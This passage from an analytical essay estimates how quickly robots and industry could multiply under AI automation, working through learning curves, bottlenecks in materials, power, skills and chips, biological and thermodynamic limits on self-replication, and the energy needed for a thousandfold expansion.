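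Growth could also accelerate, because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Forethought expects, based on studies of other industries, that the number of robots will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. The table applies this range to a thousandfold expansion, starting with a doubling time of one year.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time for a thousandfold expansion |
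|---|---|
| No acceleration | 10 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

Forethought extends these learning curves to 100 trillion robots, a billion times as many as today. With that many robots, the population would double in a few days at the slowest learning rate, a few hours at the middle rate, and less than a second at the fastest. Nobody could build a useful robot in under a second, so at least the fastest curve must fail before the population gets that large.

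AI depends on computer chips, which take time to make. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares three ways AI could speed up its own development. Improving software is the quickest, since training a new leading model takes about three months. Improving chip designs takes longer, because factories need around a year to make as many new chips as already exist. Building more chip factories takes years.

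But Davidson and colleagues think the slowest route, which combines all three, is the most likely to accelerate. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war, they estimate a 90% chance that it would, compared with about 50% for software alone. Doubling the number of robots can double the rate at which they build more robots, while adding researchers may not increase discoveries proportionally. Any improvement in the robots then makes the next doubling faster.

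### Mines, power, skills and permits

The simplest objection is that mines take years to build. This does not by itself prevent faster growth, because many mines can be under construction at once. If a mine takes a time L to build and demand doubles in a time T, the mines under construction must have

2^(L/T) − 1

times the capacity of the mines in operation. With three-year mines and yearly doubling, this is 7 times, which would be expensive but possible. With monthly doubling it is about 70 billion times, so growth at that speed would require much quicker ways of getting materials.

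Power sets a similar limit, which is severe but comes from engineering. A reader of *The industrial explosion* argued that Forethought had underestimated the doubling time of solar-powered factories, because building them takes energy. Suppose that a solar panel needs a year to generate the energy used to make it. Even if all the power went into making more panels, the supply could not double in less than about eight months (ln 2 of a year). Doubling every day would require panels that generated that much energy in about a day and a half.

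Skills may be the hardest part. Experienced engineers pass much of what chipmakers know to apprentices without writing it down, and data on physical work are expensive to collect. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) illustrates the possible delay with an example in which growing computing power automates mental work after 11.5 years but physical work only after 92. The example depends on an assumed gap in difficulty, so it is not a forecast. However, once one robot had learned a skill, a developer could copy it to every other robot, whereas each human apprentice has to start again.

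A few missing skills could slow everything else. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing without human labour. If robots could make everything except chips, and chip production doubled only every three years, the number of robots would eventually double every three years too.

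That limit might not apply for some time. One reader commenting on *The AI industrial explosion*, a later analysis of maximum growth rates, had assumed that advanced chips would plausibly be the main bottleneck, but on reflection thought this was unlikely to prevent fairly fast growth. Existing chip plants could switch to supplying robots. Manufacturers sell more than a billion smartphones a year, so if a robot needed as many chips as ten phones, those phones' chips would be enough for over 100 million robots.

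Forethought's estimates leave out permits, public opposition and other human obstacles. Forethought defends this by arguing that the incentives to expand would be enormous, especially if countries feared falling behind their rivals militarily. That is a reason to expect governments to relax some rules, but it doesn't show how soon they would.

### How fast can anything copy itself?

Living things double much faster than factories. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and Forethought uses these animals to suggest that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Duckweed, a floating plant that runs on sunlight, can double in under 48 hours, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Physics therefore allows a solar-powered system to double far faster than today's solar panels could.

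The comparison is imperfect because flies eat food that other organisms have already made, and no animal can make a steel beam or a computer chip. But engineers, unlike evolution, can make a large sacrifice now to build something that will speed up growth later.

A physical minimum for self-replication might come from heat. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived one as follows:

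1. If a series of molecular movements gives off heat Q at temperature T, it is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as the same series in reverse.
2. When a bacterium divides, food turns into a second cell. In the reverse process, a cell would turn back into food.
3. Averaging over all the ways this can happen shows that an irreversible change must produce a lot of entropy. In units of k, the amount is at least

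ln(g/δ),

where g is the rate at which a replicator copies itself and δ is the rate at which a new copy turns back into its raw materials.

Nobody has seen a bacterium turn back into the food it grew from, so England considered an event that should be more likely, in which all the peptide bonds that hold a cell's proteins together break by themselves within one 20-minute division. An *E. coli* cell has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each would last about 600 years on average before breaking by itself. From the chance of this event, England calculated that a dividing cell must give off at least about 42 kT of heat per bond. The real cell gives off about 220 kT per bond, less than six times the minimum.

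The heat limit would allow bacteria to grow more than six times faster, because the formula contains a logarithm and each additional kT of heat allows growth 2.7 times as fast. England concluded that *E. coli* might grow far faster without giving off more heat, and that the speed of its chemical reactions is a much tighter limit. For example, the proteins in a bacterial ribosome, the machine that makes proteins, contain about 7,500 amino acids. A ribosome adds roughly 20 a second, so it needs more than six minutes just to make the proteins for another ribosome. The fastest known bacteria, which double in just under ten minutes, are close to that.

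Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that England's formula doesn't limit growth. Anything that helps a reaction go forward also helps it go backward, so if new copies form mainly with the help of existing copies, they must also turn back into raw materials mainly with that help. The total rate of that reversal rises with the square of the population, so the rate per copy rises with the population instead of staying at the fixed value δ that the formula needs.

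Real bacteria decay differently, by dying and leaving waste. About one in 2,000 dies per generation. At that rate, the formula gives a minimum heat of only 7.6 kT for a whole cell, about 50 billion times less than England's estimate of the entropy the cell produces. Kolchinsky accepts the general link between heat and irreversibility but not its use as a speed limit. This criticism seems right, and England's own figures also allow much faster growth. Either way, the second law of thermodynamics does not explain why factories take years to double.

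Heat limits how long fast growth can last. By England's figures, an *E. coli* cell gives off about a trillionth of a watt. If one cell had unlimited food and its descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes, after 32 hours they would be giving off as much heat as the Earth receives in sunlight. Real colonies run out of food or oxygen long before then.

### A thousandfold expansion

A thousandfold expansion takes ten doublings. Suppose it starts with 100,000 humanoid robots, slightly more than Forethought says had been built by 2025. Suppose also that making each new robot and its share of the factories takes 5 billion joules. That is enough for 100 kilograms of material at 50 million joules per kilogram, which is more than steel needs and less than aluminium needs. Each robot then uses 100 watts to run, about as much as a human body.

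| Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold expansion | Power to build robots during the tenth doubling | Time until growth needs 10¹⁶ watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 8 gigawatts | 28 years |
| 1 month | 10 months | 95 gigawatts | 26 months |
| 1 day | 10 days | 2,900 gigawatts | 21 days |

The tenth doubling adds about 50 million robots. Building them in a year would take the output of about eight large nuclear reactors, so energy would not be a serious obstacle. Building them in a day would take more than 80% of the world's present electricity supply, so daily doubling would run short of power before the robots had multiplied a thousandfold, unless they also built new power stations just as quickly or needed far less energy to make.

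The last column uses Forethought's assumption that robots could use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, or about 10¹⁶ watts. A faster-growing population reaches this limit with fewer robots, because construction takes more of the power. The population would reach the limit at around 30 trillion robots if it doubled every year, and at fewer than 200 billion if it doubled every day.

Expanding all human industry a thousandfold would be much harder. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so the total would be 2 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 12% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If fusion or other reactors supplied it, the Earth would have to radiate about a sixth more heat than it does now. That would eventually warm it by around 10 °C, even without effects such as melting ice. Solar panels would add less heat, since the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, but three more doublings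 would take nearly all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.
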